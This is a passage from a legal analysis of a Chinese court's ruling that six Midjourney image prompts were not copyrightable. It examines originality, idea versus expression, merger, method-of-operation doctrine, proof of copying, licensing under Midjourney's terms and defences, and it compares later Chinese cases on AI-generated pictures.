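A claim over the whole set of prompts would have been somewhat stronger. The company had chosen five kinds of living thing and six stones and put them all into the format of one imaginary encyclopedia, and another writer might have chosen differently. The protection would be narrow, though. Wang Qian describes a short film called *Paper Kite*, whose makers generated more than ten times the footage they needed and cut it to two or three minutes. Wang regards the finished film as a compilation, so posting all of it without permission would infringe, but taking a second or two of unoriginal footage would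 not. By the same logic, anyone could reuse one of the six prompts. The user of the UNI2T account had entered all six, so the narrow scope would not by itself have been a defence.

The court can fairly answer that the company claimed its prompts as literary works and that a judge need not construct a different work for a plaintiff. It is also doubtful that the company had compiled anything, because six prompts typed into Midjourney separately are not obviously a collection. A company that published its prompts as a set, in a chosen order and with a record of what it had left out, would have a better argument, but with only six entries in a uniform format it could still lose.

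### One prompt in three versions

Rewriting prompt five shows roughly where the court's criteria would start to favour the writer. All three versions below ask for an emerald mushroom on an old manuscript page. A condensed version of the company's list might be:

> Emerald ganoderma, Art Nouveau, Alphonse Mucha, hand drawn, papyrus, encyclopedia of plants, biological notes, intricate texture, centered.

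This would fail for the same reasons as the original. The terms are standard, each could move without changing the sense, and the biological notes are missing. Adding thirty more keywords would make it more detailed without making it more personal. Someone could instead turn the list into sentences:

> Draw an emerald-green ganoderma mushroom in the Art Nouveau style of Alphonse Mucha. The picture should look like a hand-drawn page from an old encyclopedia of plants, on papyrus, with handwritten notes about the mushroom's biology. Put the mushroom in the centre and show its texture in fine detail.

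The grammar is now complete and the parts are connected, so two of the court's objections fall away. A court that took those objections literally might hesitate. It should still reject the claim, because the sentences contain the same standard choices as the list, and another person who wanted this picture could easily write something almost identical. The third version tells a story:

> Brother Anselm found the green fungus on a drowned oak. It was as hard as emerald, and it rang when he cut it. He drew it on papyrus, because the parchment had been sold to pay for candles, and gave it a border of lilies with stems like a duchess's loose hair. Underneath he wrote, "Cures nothing, but the sick ask to hold it." Draw his page.

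At 65 words, this prompt is only 16 words longer than the second version, but it does much better under the court's criteria. The events follow one another. The papyrus has a meaning within the story, so the complaint that the company had given its style and scene no special meaning does not apply here. The prompt also includes a note on the fungus instead of asking for one. Several details, such as the price of candles, are of no use to an image model. The writer included them for the way they read, so the need to describe a picture does not explain the wording. The same is true of the court's own example of a prompt that might be a work, a line of verse about snow.

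The wording becomes original somewhere between the second and third versions. If the writer added only Anselm's inscription to the second version, the case would be close. A court might find that sentence original and treat the rest as ordinary instructions. "Draw his page" would not count as original in either version.

The third version never names Mucha or Art Nouveau, so the model has only the lilies and the loose hair to suggest the style, and it may well produce something medieval. A user who needed a picture in Mucha's style would have to add his name, which any other user is also free to do. People who write prompts to get predictable pictures therefore have little reason to write the kind of prose the court was willing to protect.

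## Separating the idea from its expression

The Huangpu court's second ground was that the six prompts were only ideas for pictures, so they would have failed even if they had been original. The court treated ideas as abstract things, such as concepts, theories and creative plans, and expression as something concrete. In the extracts that Sookman reproduces, it described the core of the prompts as a list of visual elements, artistic style and form of presentation, which amounted to the idea of "what kind of painting I want the AI to generate". To the court, only the particular lines and colours that showed the turquoise butterfly's form and details, or the emotional atmosphere of the painting, could be expression. Judge Hu likewise told Huanqiu that the prompts were abstract instructions about a creative goal.

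This ground matters most when the idea is new and the wording is ordinary. Even if someone were the first to think of drawing a deep-sea jellyfish in aquamarine in the style of Mucha, other people could still use the combination. The ground also matters beyond art because, as Jung points out, most of the prompts that businesses build up are lists of keywords and conditions.

### A painting of snow and a line of verse

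The court illustrated the distinction with two kinds of prompt about snow. Prompts such as "write an article about snow" or "create a painting of snow" give only a theme, and the court said they usually count as ideas. But a user might type "Suddenly, like a spring breeze overnight, thousands of pear trees blossomed" and ask the AI to create something from it. The court said this prompt might be a protected work, because it goes beyond a functional instruction and shows "unique language choices and artistic expression".

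The line is a famous couplet from "Song of White Snow" by Cen Shen, an eighth-century Tang poet. It describes trees after a night of snow as if a spring wind had brought pear trees into flower, and it never mentions the snow. Someone could report the same event by writing that it snowed overnight and the trees are white, without using any of Cen Shen's expression.

Cen Shen's lines have long been free for anyone to use, so the court must have had in mind equally distinctive lines by a living writer. An image model given only the couplet might well paint an orchard in April when the user wanted snow. The couplet also doesn't specify the lines or colours of a painting, so under the test the court applied to the turquoise butterfly, it would have been an idea too.

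### The text and the picture

The court therefore seems to have used two tests. It looked for expression in the words of the couplet, but for the company's prompts it looked in the picture, although the company had claimed only the words.

The same words can be expression in a text but only an idea for a picture. A novelist's description of a face is part of the novel's expression, and another novelist who copies it may infringe. A painter who paints a portrait from it still has to decide every line, so for the painter the description is mostly an idea. Zhang Jinping (2025) applies this distinction to AI in *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护*, writing that an original prompt can be protected as a literary work, but that even a very detailed prompt is only an idea in relation to the picture, because a prompt consists of words and a picture consists of visual elements.

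Whether a prompt specifies an image's lines and colours is relevant to a dispute over the picture. Li claimed the picture in his case, and the Beijing Internet Court found that he owned it, even though it acknowledged that his prompts had not fully told Stable Diffusion which lines and colours to draw. If the same question decided claims over words, every poem and screenplay would be excluded, since no written text contains the lines of a drawing. The defendants also applied reasoning about pictures to a claim over words when they cited the US Copyright Office's view that prompts are instructions conveying unprotected ideas.

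But the company would probably have lost even under a corrected test. Its prompts name the features of a picture in the plainest available words, so very little is left to protect once the ideas are set aside. Paraphrasing prompt two as "a symmetrical drawing on papyrus of a blue-green butterfly, in Mucha's manner, with biological notes" keeps almost everything in it, whereas a paraphrase of Cen Shen's couplet loses the image of blossom. The court's reasoning would have been stronger if it had said that the prompts named features without describing any of them in the company's own words.

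An American case that Zhang discusses, *Rogers v. Koons* (1992), shows how little a bare list of features covers. Rogers had photographed a couple with eight dogs, and the defendant made a sculpture from the photograph. The court ruled that Rogers owned his particular version of the scene, including the arrangement and the light, but not the idea of a couple sitting on a bench with eight dogs. "A couple on a bench with eight dogs" would make a good prompt, but it describes only the idea, which the court left free for others to use.

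The company's best answer is that enough detail can turn a collection of ideas into expression. Courts accept this for plots. In 2014 a Beijing court found that a television drama had infringed the novelist Chiung Yao's rights by taking a detailed series of events from one of her stories, although anyone could have used the story's basic premise of a baby girl exchanged for a boy. The events in such a plot depend on one another, and the author has worked out how. But the features in prompt five hardly depend on one another. The company could have replaced the mushroom with a fern and kept the rest, and it did almost exactly that with gemstones in its two butterfly prompts.

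### Film scripts, stage designs and recipes

The company compared its prompts to film scripts. A script gives directors and actors the story structure, shot breakdown and atmosphere they use to make the film. The company argued that a prompt similarly gives Midjourney the "semantic guidance" and "style clues" it uses to render a picture. The company also compared prompts to stage design plans and outlines of literary works.

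A script can be a work even though other people use it to make a film, but it is not protected for being a set of instructions. A reader who never sees the film can still follow the characters, dialogue and plot, and someone who copied the script would take all of these even if nobody ever shot a scene. The prompts resemble the least protected parts of a script, such as a heading that places a scene in a kitchen at night or a producer's note asking for an Art Nouveau look.

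Stage designs help the company even less. A designer usually delivers drawings or a model, which contain particular shapes and colours. If the designer sent only a note reading "papyrus, gold frame, mirror symmetry", the workshop would still have to design the set. An outline of a novel is a closer comparison, but copyright protects an outline because of the specific events its author has worked out, so a note that the book will be a sad romance set in Shanghai would not be enough.

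A recipe is a better comparison than any of these because it lists what should go into a result and leaves somebody else to produce it. American courts generally don't protect a bare list of ingredients and the steps for combining them, however much skill went into developing the dish. In *Publications International v. Meredith*, a 1996 case about a book of yogurt recipes, a federal appeals court refused protection because the recipes contained only ingredients and functional directions. The court indicated that recipes with a creative narrative might be treated differently. A cook who introduces a plum cake recipe with a paragraph about her grandmother's kitchen can hold the copyright in that paragraph, but she can't use it to stop others from baking the cake.

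Prompt five is close to a recipe's ingredients list. The rewritten version, with its story of Brother Anselm and the green fungus, is closer to the paragraph about the grandmother. The comparison fails in one respect, because a good recipe controls the dish fairly tightly, while Midjourney decides most of what appears in the picture. That difference weakens the company's case if it claims the picture, but it doesn't affect whether the words of the prompt are expression.

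### Whether there were other ways to say it

When an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways, copyright law doesn't protect the wording, because that would in practice give the author control over the idea, which copyright doesn't protect either. Chinese lawyers call this limited expression, and American lawyers call it merger, because the idea and its expression have merged. The rules of a simple prize draw are a typical example, since there are few ways to tell people to write their name on a card and post it by a deadline.

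The company denied that the rule applied. It said that its prompts were in natural language, with plenty of room for creativity, and that no fixed format or standard dictated their form. It added that they were not software code, so no programming language restricted them either.

Taken as a whole, the prompts pass this test. Someone could write prompt five as a paragraph, and even with the wording fixed, its eleven phrases could go in 39,916,800 different orders. The separate phrases are different, because there is hardly any way to ask for papyrus without the word "papyrus", or for Mucha's style without his name. Some features are also standard for the subject. Zhang mentions *Kaplan v. Stock Market Photo Agency*, an American case about a photograph of a businessman about to jump from a building. The suit, the tall building and the ledge were free to copy because they were standard elements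 of such a scene. Handwritten notes and old paper are also standard in a picture of an antique encyclopedia.

The company also weakened its position by arguing that the technology required lists. The more the technology determines a prompt's form, the fewer ways there are to write it, which strengthens the case for limited expression. The company could have avoided this contradiction by saying that it preferred lists.

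In Sookman's extracts, the court rejected the claim without relying on limited expression. It didn't need to, because a writer with millions of alternatives may still have chosen an ordinary one.

### Whether a prompt is a method of operation

The defendants also argued that prompts were methods, which copyright does not protect. Article 9(2) of the TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, and Article 2 of the WIPO Copyright Treaty both exclude "ideas, procedures, methods of operation or mathematical concepts as such" from copyright protection, and both treaties bind China. The Huangpu court did not address the defendants' argument in the extracts, but Sookman suggests that a court outside China might.

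He cites two software cases. The first is *Lotus Development Corporation v. Borland International, Inc* (1995), decided by the First Circuit, a US federal appeals court. It concerned the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3, which users controlled through 469 commands, such as "Copy" and "Print", arranged in more than 50 menus. Borland copied the whole arrangement into its own spreadsheet so that people who knew Lotus 1-2-3 could switch without learning new commands. They could also keep their macros, the sequences of commands they had saved to run with one keystroke.

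The trial judge had ruled for Lotus, partly because its developers could have chosen other words for the commands. The First Circuit reversed, defining a method of operation as the means by which a person operates something, whether a car, a food processor or a computer. It accepted that the developers had made some expressive choices, but held that these made no difference "if specific words are essential to operating something". Users could not work the program without the commands, which the court compared to the buttons on a video recorder. The exclusion is therefore harsher on copyright owners than the rule on limited expression, because a defendant doesn't have to show that there were few alternatives.

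The decision is famous but did not become a national precedent. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but split evenly, as the First Circuit later recounted, which left the ruling in place. Lotus had argued in its petition to the Court that the First Circuit's approach conflicted with that of other federal appeals courts.

The second case is *SAS Institute Inc. v World Programming Ltd* (2012), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. SAS Institute sold software for statistical analysis, and its customers wrote small programs, called scripts, in a language that SAS had devised. World Programming built a rival system that could run the same scripts. According to the law report in *WLR Daily* (2012), the court held that the functions of a computer program, its programming language and the format of its data files are not expression of that program, so copyright in the program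 does not cover them.

The fact that people operate Midjourney by typing a prompt does not make the prompt unprotected. The First Circuit said that its rule would apply to commands that users typed or spoke, but Lotus and SAS had claimed rights over commands or a language that everybody needed in order to use a product in the same way. Nobody needs the company's 26 words about a turquoise butterfly to operate Midjourney, which accepts almost any text. The settings that users type after a prompt, such as the one for a picture's proportions, are much more like Lotus's commands. The prompt itself is more like a script that a customer wrote in the SAS language, and nobody disputed who owned those scripts.

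These exact words do not become a method just because, as a defendant could argue, they are essential for getting this particular picture. By that reasoning, the text of a play would be a method of operating actors, since a company has to use Cao Yu's lines to perform *Thunderstorm*.

A useful function does not disqualify a text from copyright either. Wu compares prompts with computer code, which people also write to make a machine do something. A US appeals court recognised code as a literary work in 1983. Wu concludes that copyright cannot cover what a prompt does but may cover original wording in it. The company insisted that its prompts were nothing like code, and so gave up a useful example of a protected text written for a machine. However, the example would not have settled the claim, because Chinese law lists software separately from literary works.

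In the SAS case the CJEU also considered the user manual. It said that keywords and commands on their own are not an author's intellectual creation, but that an author may be creative in choosing, ordering and combining them. For the six prompts, the question is therefore again whether the company's selection was original. A court that wanted to reject the claim would do better to find the wording too ordinary than to call it a method of operation.

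### Free language and room for AI

The court gave two policy reasons for its decision, both about "short instructions, keyword combinations" and similar prompts. It feared that copyright in them would take common language out of free use and hold back AI. The court reasoned that varied prompts lead AI systems into new fields, and that too many rights would drastically reduce the instructions and data available to them. DDG similarly warns that protection would amount to a monopoly over creative concepts and styles.

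Independent creation does not infringe, so the strength of the first reason depends on how hard independent creation is to prove. Zhang explains that a Chinese plaintiff usually has to show only that the defendant could have seen the work, for example because it was already public, and that the two works are substantially similar. Midjourney had made the company's prompts public, so anyone who later typed a similar list might have to explain where the words came from. Few people keep records of how they chose prompt words such as "butterfly, papyrus, mirror symmetry".

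A court could reduce this risk by protecting short prompts only against nearly exact copying. Kim Hyun-kyung, in *생성형AI 창작과 ‘아이디어·표현 이분법’의 한계 검토*, proposes something like this for AI output. Courts would first set aside common styles and anything the machine produced by itself, then give the remaining human contribution "thin" protection, which only a virtually identical copy would infringe. Applied to prompts, this rule would still have made the user of the UNI2T account an infringer, and it would address much of the court's concern about language. Two strangers might both type "turquoise butterfly, papyrus", but they are very unlikely to type the same 26 words in the same order.

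Narrow protection would also have drawbacks. A deliberate copier could avoid infringement by swapping "papyrus" for "parchment", while a cautious user might still give in to a threatening letter. Even narrow protection requires some originality, and the court had found none in these six prompts. The concern about language is a good reason to be strict with short, ordinary prompts. It would not justify refusing protection to a long and distinctive one, and the court did not use it that way.

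The concern about AI innovation is less convincing. Copyright in the company's wording would not stop anyone from asking for a gemstone butterfly in different words, so it is hard to see why the supply of instructions would fall drastically. A platform that wants to reuse its customers' prompts can ask for permission in its terms of service. Wu predicts that protection would instead encourage people to write better prompts and help a market for them develop.

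Neither prediction has much evidence behind it, and a court may not need to choose between them. Wan and Li (2026) argue in *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现* that copyright law only has to let the AI industry function normally and should not change its principles to give the industry extra incentives. They are writing about AI output, but the argument applies equally well to prompts. It counts against Wu's case for protecting prompts to build a market, and against refusing copyright to an otherwise qualifying text because refusal might help AI companies.

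## Proving who copied the prompt, and what was copied

The company would have lost even if the six prompts had been works. According to China IP Law Update's summary, the court's third ground was that the company had not proved that the defendants controlled UNI2T, the Midjourney account whose user had entered the identical prompts. This gap was serious because the company claimed rights only in the words of the prompts. It had evidence of what the defendants did with pictures, but the words had been copied in the UNI2T account.

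### The evidence about the accounts

The company could point to the near-identical pictures on Xiaohongshu and in the art book, and to the matching prompts under UNI2T, but it needed evidence connecting the pictures to the prompts.

Whoever used UNI2T almost certainly copied the prompts, because six identical prompts are too many for a coincidence. But anyone could see the prompts on Midjourney, so a stranger could have used UNI2T, and the defendants could have taken pictures from that stranger's public gallery without entering any prompts themselves. This may not be the most likely explanation, but a Chinese claimant normally has to show that a disputed fact is highly probable, and matching prompts alone do not rule this explanation out.

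Some accounts of the case make the link sound firmer. Judge Hu told Huanqiu that the prompts behind Zhu and Sheng's pictures matched the company's exactly. The remark is part of a description of how the company decided to sue, so it probably reflects what the company believed. Jung states as fact that the defendants entered the same prompts, which goes further than the court did. TechNode's *AI prompts found not copyrightable in a court case in China* (2025) is more careful and describes them as "accused of" doing so.

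The best evidence would have been the email address, payment details and login records for UNI2T. In 2022 people used Midjourney through Discord, a chat service, so Discord would have held some of these records too. Both companies are American, and obtaining their records for a case in a Shanghai district court could easily have cost more than the 9,000 yuan the plaintiff was claiming.

The picture files might have been easier to use as evidence. Separate runs of a prompt with different seeds almost never produce exactly the same picture, so an exact match between the art book and UNI2T's gallery would show where the book's picture came from. The defendants could still have downloaded it from the gallery. But if they had repeatedly posted pictures within minutes of UNI2T creating them, the explanation involving the stranger would be much less plausible.

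A claimant can also ask the court to make the defendants explain how they produced their pictures. Chinese courts can order a party to hand over evidence it controls, and can hold a refusal against that party. People who publish pictures under their own names in an art book should be able to say which account they used to make them.

Rerunning the prompts would have helped less. In Li's case over the picture of a young woman, the Beijing Internet Court had Stable Diffusion tested at the hearing and found that changing individual prompts or settings changed the picture. A similar test on the 2022 version of Midjourney might show that the company's prompts tend to produce pictures like those in the art book, but it could not show who typed the prompts.

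The Supreme People's Court's opinion of September 2026 would not have filled the gap either. Liu Yan (2026), in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, reports that AI developers who deny infringement must give evidence about their training data and how their models work, because outsiders cannot obtain it. The same reasoning would apply to an account holder, who can obtain login records that the claimant cannot, but Liu reports no similar duty for users.

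The company also had to show that the account BYShanC was its own. This is usually easier, since an account holder can log in before a notary or a judge, and the court did not dismiss the claim on this point. But owning the account does not prove that the company owns the text in it. Under Article 18 of the Copyright Law, employees generally keep the copyright in what they write for work, unless a contract says otherwise, while the employer has priority in using it. A company can instead argue under Article 11 that it counts as the author because it directed the writing and took responsibility for it.

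### Which acts could infringe

Chinese courts commonly ask whether the defendant had access to the work, whether the two works are substantially similar, and whether the defendant used the work in a way that the law reserves to its owner, as Ding Wenjie and Zhang Weiyu (2020) explain in *试论著作权侵权案件中的实质性相似判断*. They add that copying is not hard to establish when the two works are identical. The UNI2T prompts were identical to the company's, which were public, so access and similarity would have been fairly easy to prove.

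It is harder to match the defendants' alleged acts to the four rights the company claimed. The table assumes that a prompt is a work and that no licence or exception applies.

| Act | What happens to the words | Rights in the prompt that it could infringe |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting the prompt to Midjourney | Midjourney stores a new copy under the user's account | Reproduction |
| Leaving the entry in a public gallery | Other people can read the words when they choose | Dissemination over networks, and attribution if the entry omits the author |
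| Posting only the picture on Xiaohongshu | The words do not appear | Probably none of the four |
| Printing only the picture in a book | The words do not appear | Probably none of the four |
| Printing the prompt in a book | Readers receive copies of the words | Reproduction, distribution, and attribution if the book omits the author |

Article 10 of the Copyright Law, which Chen Yuwen (2024) quotes in *以中國大陸地區AIGC第一案為視角談人工智能及其生成物的著作權法問題*, defines reproduction broadly enough to include printing, photocopying and digitising. Chinese law has no express rule on temporary copies, so it is unclear whether a copy that lasts only while the model is running counts as a reproduction. The UNI2T entries were lasting copies, because they were still there when the company searched for them.

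The defendants argued that entering a prompt is not publication, just as typing a question into Baidu is not. This would answer only part of the claim, since a person can reproduce a text without publishing it. The comparison is also weak for a public Midjourney account, because Midjourney showed people's prompts beside their pictures, while Baidu doesn't show users each other's searches.

The art book distributed copies of pictures to the public, and would have distributed the prompts only if it had printed them. Attribution raises the same problem, because a credit under a picture identifies who made the picture and wouldn't normally indicate who wrote the prompt.

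The company's best evidence was therefore of acts that its claimed copyright did not cover. The UNI2T user's acts were the most likely to infringe, but the company could not identify that user.

A claim based on a picture fits such acts more easily. On 3 November 2025, three days before the prompts judgment, another Shanghai district court, in Jinshan, decided *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*. A defendant surnamed Li had collected images of the plaintiff's Medusa character and used them to train a LoRA, a small add-on that teaches an image model a particular subject. The court ruled that Li had reproduced the character by collecting the images and by training, publishing and using the LoRA, and had infringed the network right by putting related albums and videos online. That plaintiff had rights in the character, which was visible in the images, whereas the company in the prompts case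 claimed rights in wording that viewers could not read from its jellyfish.

### Whether a picture copies its prompt

According to Sookman, the company was trying to stop the use of the pictures by claiming copyright in the prompts. That works only if a picture made from a prompt also uses the prompt's expression.

A picture of a turquoise butterfly does not reproduce prompt two in any ordinary sense, because nobody could recover the prompt's 26 words from it. A more natural claim would have been infringement of the adaptation right, which covers turning a work into a new one, such as a novel into a comic. The company did not include adaptation among the four rights it said the defendants had infringed.

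A recent Tianjin case shows when such a claim can succeed. *AI漫剧一键生成，随意使用他人文字作品算不算侵权？* (*Beijing Daily*, 2026) reports that the defendant put someone else's complete text into an AI tool and posted the comic drama it generated. The judge at the Heping District People's Court compared the drama with the text sentence by sentence, found that their expression overlapped heavily, and treated the defendant's act as adaptation. The parties then settled through mediation, and the defendant deleted the drama and paid compensation.

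The UNI2T user had also put another person's words into an AI system, but the Tianjin drama kept enough of the original for a judge to compare the two line by line. The butterfly picture takes its subject, material, style and symmetrical layout from prompt two, and these are all ideas. A claim of adaptation would probably have failed for the same reason as the company's other claims.

The Tianjin judge relied on article 12 of the Supreme People's Court's opinion. It makes AI users liable if they knew or should have known of an earlier work and generated a substantially similar one without a valid defence. Because the article compares the earlier work with the output, it suits a novelist whose plot reappears in an AI video better than a prompt writer whose text produced a picture.

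The story of Brother Anselm, the third version of prompt five, would be a closer case. If the model wrote "Cures nothing, but the sick ask to hold it" beneath the fungus, the picture would reproduce a whole sentence of the prompt. Midjourney could rarely spell words correctly in 2022, but newer models often can. A picture that showed only a green fungus and a border of lilies would probably copy only ideas.

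Sookman notes that the court did not consider someone who makes similar pictures from prompts they wrote independently. That person would have copied nothing, so even a successful claim over the prompts would not have stopped them.

### Midjourney's terms of service

Midjourney's terms in 2022 gave some support to the defendants' argument that prompts entered an open public domain. They described the service as an open community in which other people could use and remix images and prompts posted publicly. Users also gave Midjourney a permanent, worldwide, royalty-free licence to copy, adapt, display and distribute their prompts, and to pass those permissions on. Images were public by default, and users had to pay extra to keep them private.

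The 2025 version kept these rules and offered privacy through a "Stealth" feature on the more expensive plans. Midjourney has revised its terms several times, so a litigant should obtain the versions in force when the claimant posted the prompt and when the defendant copied it.

These terms create a **licence**, which is permission from somebody who still holds the copyright and covers only certain people and uses. A text in the **public domain**, by contrast, has no copyright holder, so anyone may print, sell or adapt it. A Midjourney user who re-enters a public prompt is doing what the terms allow. A publisher who has never used Midjourney and prints the same prompt in an anthology would have much more trouble relying on them. Under Article 29 of the Copyright Law, a licensee may not exercise rights that the owner has not expressly licensed.

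Permission to remix a text does not clearly include permission to leave out its author's name, so the company's attribution claim might have needed a separate answer.

The licence was probably the defendants' strongest defence if the prompts were works and the defendants had typed them. The company had posted its prompts publicly on a service whose terms allowed other users to remix them. This defence would apply equally to a prompt containing a fine poem, so literary quality would not have helped the company.

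Relying on the licence was awkward for the defendants, however, because they denied that anyone could prove they controlled UNI2T. They could argue both that they did not copy and that any copying was permitted, but to show that the licence covered them, they might have had to say which Midjourney account they did use.

The court dismissed the claim without deciding what the terms allowed. Jung recommends that companies check what rights an AI service's terms give the provider and others over text that users enter. Jung also warns that the ruling does not make every public prompt free to use.

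### The personal-learning defence

The defendants also said any use had been for personal study. Article 24 of the Copyright Law allows people to use another person's published work for their own study, research or appreciation without permission or payment. They must name the author and the work, and their use must not conflict with the work's normal use or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests.

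Someone who types a stranger's prompt into Midjourney to see how "Mirror symmetry" affects the picture fits this description quite well. Copying the whole prompt is not a strong objection, because half of it would not reproduce the effect the learner wants to study.

Publication makes the defence much harder to maintain, because an art book is meant for other readers and a Xiaohongshu post reaches the public. The company also alleged that the defendants had used the pictures commercially. The defendants could reply that they had published only the pictures and had used the words privately. This argument is stronger than it first appears, because the claim concerned only the words. But a court could consider why they had typed the prompts. If they needed six illustrations for a book, they were using the prompts to produce it, even if they also learned from them.

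The defence is also hard to reconcile with the argument that entering a prompt is not publication. Article 24 covers only published works, so the defendants needed the company's prompts to count as published. They could have said that typing the prompts was private and that Midjourney published them by displaying them publicly. That would save the defence, but it would also suggest that the UNI2T user had published the prompts again.

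### What a claimant would need to prove

A company bringing a similar claim would need evidence on these points, roughly in this order:

1. **The text and its date.** The claimant needs the exact prompt and a reliable record of when somebody wrote it. After the Wuhan case over an AI-assisted video series, the judge advised creators to keep prompt drafts, generation records, original project files and proof of first publication, as He Zhengxin and Zheng Yaman report.
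2. **A protected work.** The wording must be original expression, which the six prompts were not.
3. **Ownership.** The claimant must connect itself to the account and show that it holds the rights of the person who wrote the text.
4. **The defendant's identity.** Account records, original files or an admission should connect the defendant to the copying. In Wuhan, the defendant had posted the series on an account that it operated.
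5. **Copying.** The claimant must show that the defendant could have seen the prompt and that the two texts match closely enough.
6. **An infringing act.** Each act must fit a right that the claimant has pleaded. A claim against a picture should include adaptation and identify the original expression that the picture took from the text.
7. **An answer to the defences.** The claimant should have the relevant terms of service ready, along with any evidence of publication or sale that undermines a claim of personal study.
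8. **Loss.** In the Wuhan case neither side proved the claimant's loss, the defendant's profit or a normal licence fee. The court awarded 20,000 yuan for all 47 episodes, including expenses, after considering factors such as the series' length, how widely it had spread and the defendant's fault. A claimant with six short prompts should probably expect much less.

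## Checking the image, and the ruling's weight in China

The company could have claimed copyright in its pictures instead of its prompts, or in both. By November 2025 Chinese courts had upheld at least two claims to AI pictures and dismissed at least two others. A court in Wuhan has since upheld a claim to a video series.

| Case | What the claimant had made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Li v. Liu*, Beijing, November 2023 | A portrait, with Stable Diffusion | Claim succeeded: 500 yuan and an apology |
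| Half-heart case, Changshu, announced March 2025 | A night scene, with Midjourney and Photoshop | Claim succeeded: 10,000 yuan and an apology |
| Butterfly chairs case, Zhangjiagang, March 2025 | Three chair designs, with Midjourney | Claim failed |
| Cat pendant case, Beijing, announced September 2025 | A jewellery picture, with an AI image generator | Claim failed |
| Micro-drama case, Wuhan, published October 2026 | A 47-episode series, with several AI tools | Claim succeeded: 20,000 yuan |

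### How Li made the portrait

Li's picture of a young woman at dusk has an unusually full record, because he gave the court a video that repeated each step. The judgment, Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023), lists what he did:

1. He downloaded a free Stable Diffusion package, a version of the model for drawing Asian faces, and a LoRA for women in traditional Chinese dress.
2. He typed a prompt of about 25 terms, including "film grain", "Golden Hour" and "Cinematic".
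3. He added a negative prompt, which is a list of things the model should keep out of the picture. It had more than a hundred terms. Li wrote the first eight, such as "cartoon" and "anime", and copied all the others from a forum post. The copied part asks the model three times to avoid bad hands.
4. He set the number of noise-removal steps to 33, the height to 768, the guidance scale (how closely the model follows the prompt) to 9 and the seed to 2692150200. This gave him a first picture.
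5. He changed the weight of the LoRA to 0.75, then lowered the seed by one, then added nine terms to the prompt, including "shy" and "masterpiece". Each change produced a new picture, and he published the last one.

Li's prompt is a list of stock terms, much like the company's. The Huangpu court would probably not have treated it as a literary work, but Li claimed copyright only in the picture.

The Beijing court excluded "mechanical" results, which anyone would reach by following the same formula. It found that Li's picture was not one of them, partly because different terms or settings had produced different pictures at the hearing. But changing the seed also produces a different picture, and nobody can foresee what lowering it by one will do. The variation therefore shows that the process was not mechanical, but not how much of the result was due to Li. The court also credited him with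 choosing the prompts and their order, but did not discuss the copied terms when it assessed originality.

Li had asked for 5,000 yuan. The court awarded 500, the minimum the Copyright Law allows when a court cannot work out the loss, the profit or a normal licence fee. Liu had shown that an online seller offered more than 12,000 AI pictures of women for 9.9 yuan, but the court was not convinced that those pictures were comparable. It also ordered Liu to post an apology for at least 24 hours. Neither side appealed, and Huanqiu reports that Li gave up the money because he cared more about the legal standard.

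The English translation of the judgment misdates the picture to 2 April 2023, a month after Liu's article appeared. The Chinese text gives 24 February.

### Half a heart and three chairs

The designer in the Changshu case, Lin Chen, did more work on his picture by hand. Huanqiu's *AI生成作品究竟有没有著作权?这起判例很典型* reports that he revised his keywords dozens of times to adjust the size, number, lighting and shape of heart balloons on the Huangpu River. The hearts were still not good enough, so he edited them in Photoshop, put the result back into the AI tool and repeated the process. He registered the finished picture as a work of fine art in April 2023.

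Two companies later used the picture in their online publicity and built a physical half-heart installation. Lin said they had removed a tower and his name from the picture. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the Changshu court found that Lin's prompts and later changes reflected his own choices and arrangement. It held that the companies had infringed his copyright by posting the picture without permission or credit. Building the installation was not infringement, because Lin's copyright covered the flat picture he had registered, and half a heart floating on water was an idea that many earlier works had used. Neither side appealed.

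In Zhangjiagang, a designer surnamed Feng asked Midjourney for a "Children's chair with jelly texture, shape of cute pink butterfly", with a glass texture and a light background. She posted three pictures and her prompts on Xiaohongshu, hoping to attract a furniture maker. A group of businesses discussed a licence with her, but the talks failed. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the businesses then used her prompts to generate similar designs, modified them over several rounds, and made and sold the chairs. Feng sued for 200,000 yuan and lost.

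The Zhangjiagang court protected AI-assisted content only if a person had contributed enough original thought. It required clear records of the process showing distinctive choices and changes, such as refining the prompt or adjusting the settings. Feng had used the first results of a single round. She also could not regenerate the same pictures from nearly identical prompts, and she accepted that the results were random.

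Being unable to repeat a picture is not a good reason to deny authorship. A photographer who catches a breaking wave cannot take the same photograph again but is still its author. Li could repeat his steps because he ran Stable Diffusion himself and knew the seed, which reflects his software and record-keeping more than his creativity. Feng made no later choices, and that was a much better reason to reject her claim.

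Reports differ on whether she appealed. Asia Business Daily's *AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright"… First Ruling in China* says nobody did. Technology's Legal Edge reports that she appealed to the Suzhou Intermediate People's Court and lost. The second account is more likely because it is later and names the court, but the decision is final in either case.

Technology's Legal Edge attributes the different outcomes to the number of rounds. Lin and Li kept revising, while Feng stopped at the first results. This is a useful rule of thumb, but rounds matter only as opportunities to choose. Someone could press the same button forty times, and so work longer than Feng, without deciding anything about how the chair should look.

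### What the courts accept as proof

A person who made careful choices can still lose for lack of records. In the cat pendant case, a creator surnamed Zhou sued a Beijing technology company that had been a business partner. Zhou had shared a picture called "Cat Crystal Diamond Pendant" in a WeChat group and later found the company using it in promotions. The company argued that both sides had worked on the materials and prompts, and that Zhou could not prove how the picture was made.

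Zhou had kept no generation records and tried to recreate the picture during the lawsuit. National Law Review's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* (2025) reports that the court called this an "after-the-fact simulation". Zhou had used a function that suggests words for a finished picture, so the result was a description of the pendant, not the original instructions. An appeal court upheld the decision.

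Li's video was also a later reconstruction, and the same court accepted it in 2023. But he had his original prompts, settings and seed, and Liu offered no competing account of who made the picture. A claimant might not get similar treatment now, especially in a dispute with a former collaborator.

Judge Wang Yanjie, commenting on the pendant case, said that the burden of proof is the same for AI pictures as for traditional works. However, generating a picture takes much less intellectual effort than painting one, so courts need to look more closely at what each person did. She recommended keeping prompts, successive versions, sketches, and records of selection and changes. (Screenshots taken at the time would be much harder to dispute than a reconstruction.)

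In Changshu, the judges logged in to the platform during the hearing and reviewed the login process, the user information and the changes to the prompts, according to National Law Review. This method works well for Midjourney because it stores a user's past work.

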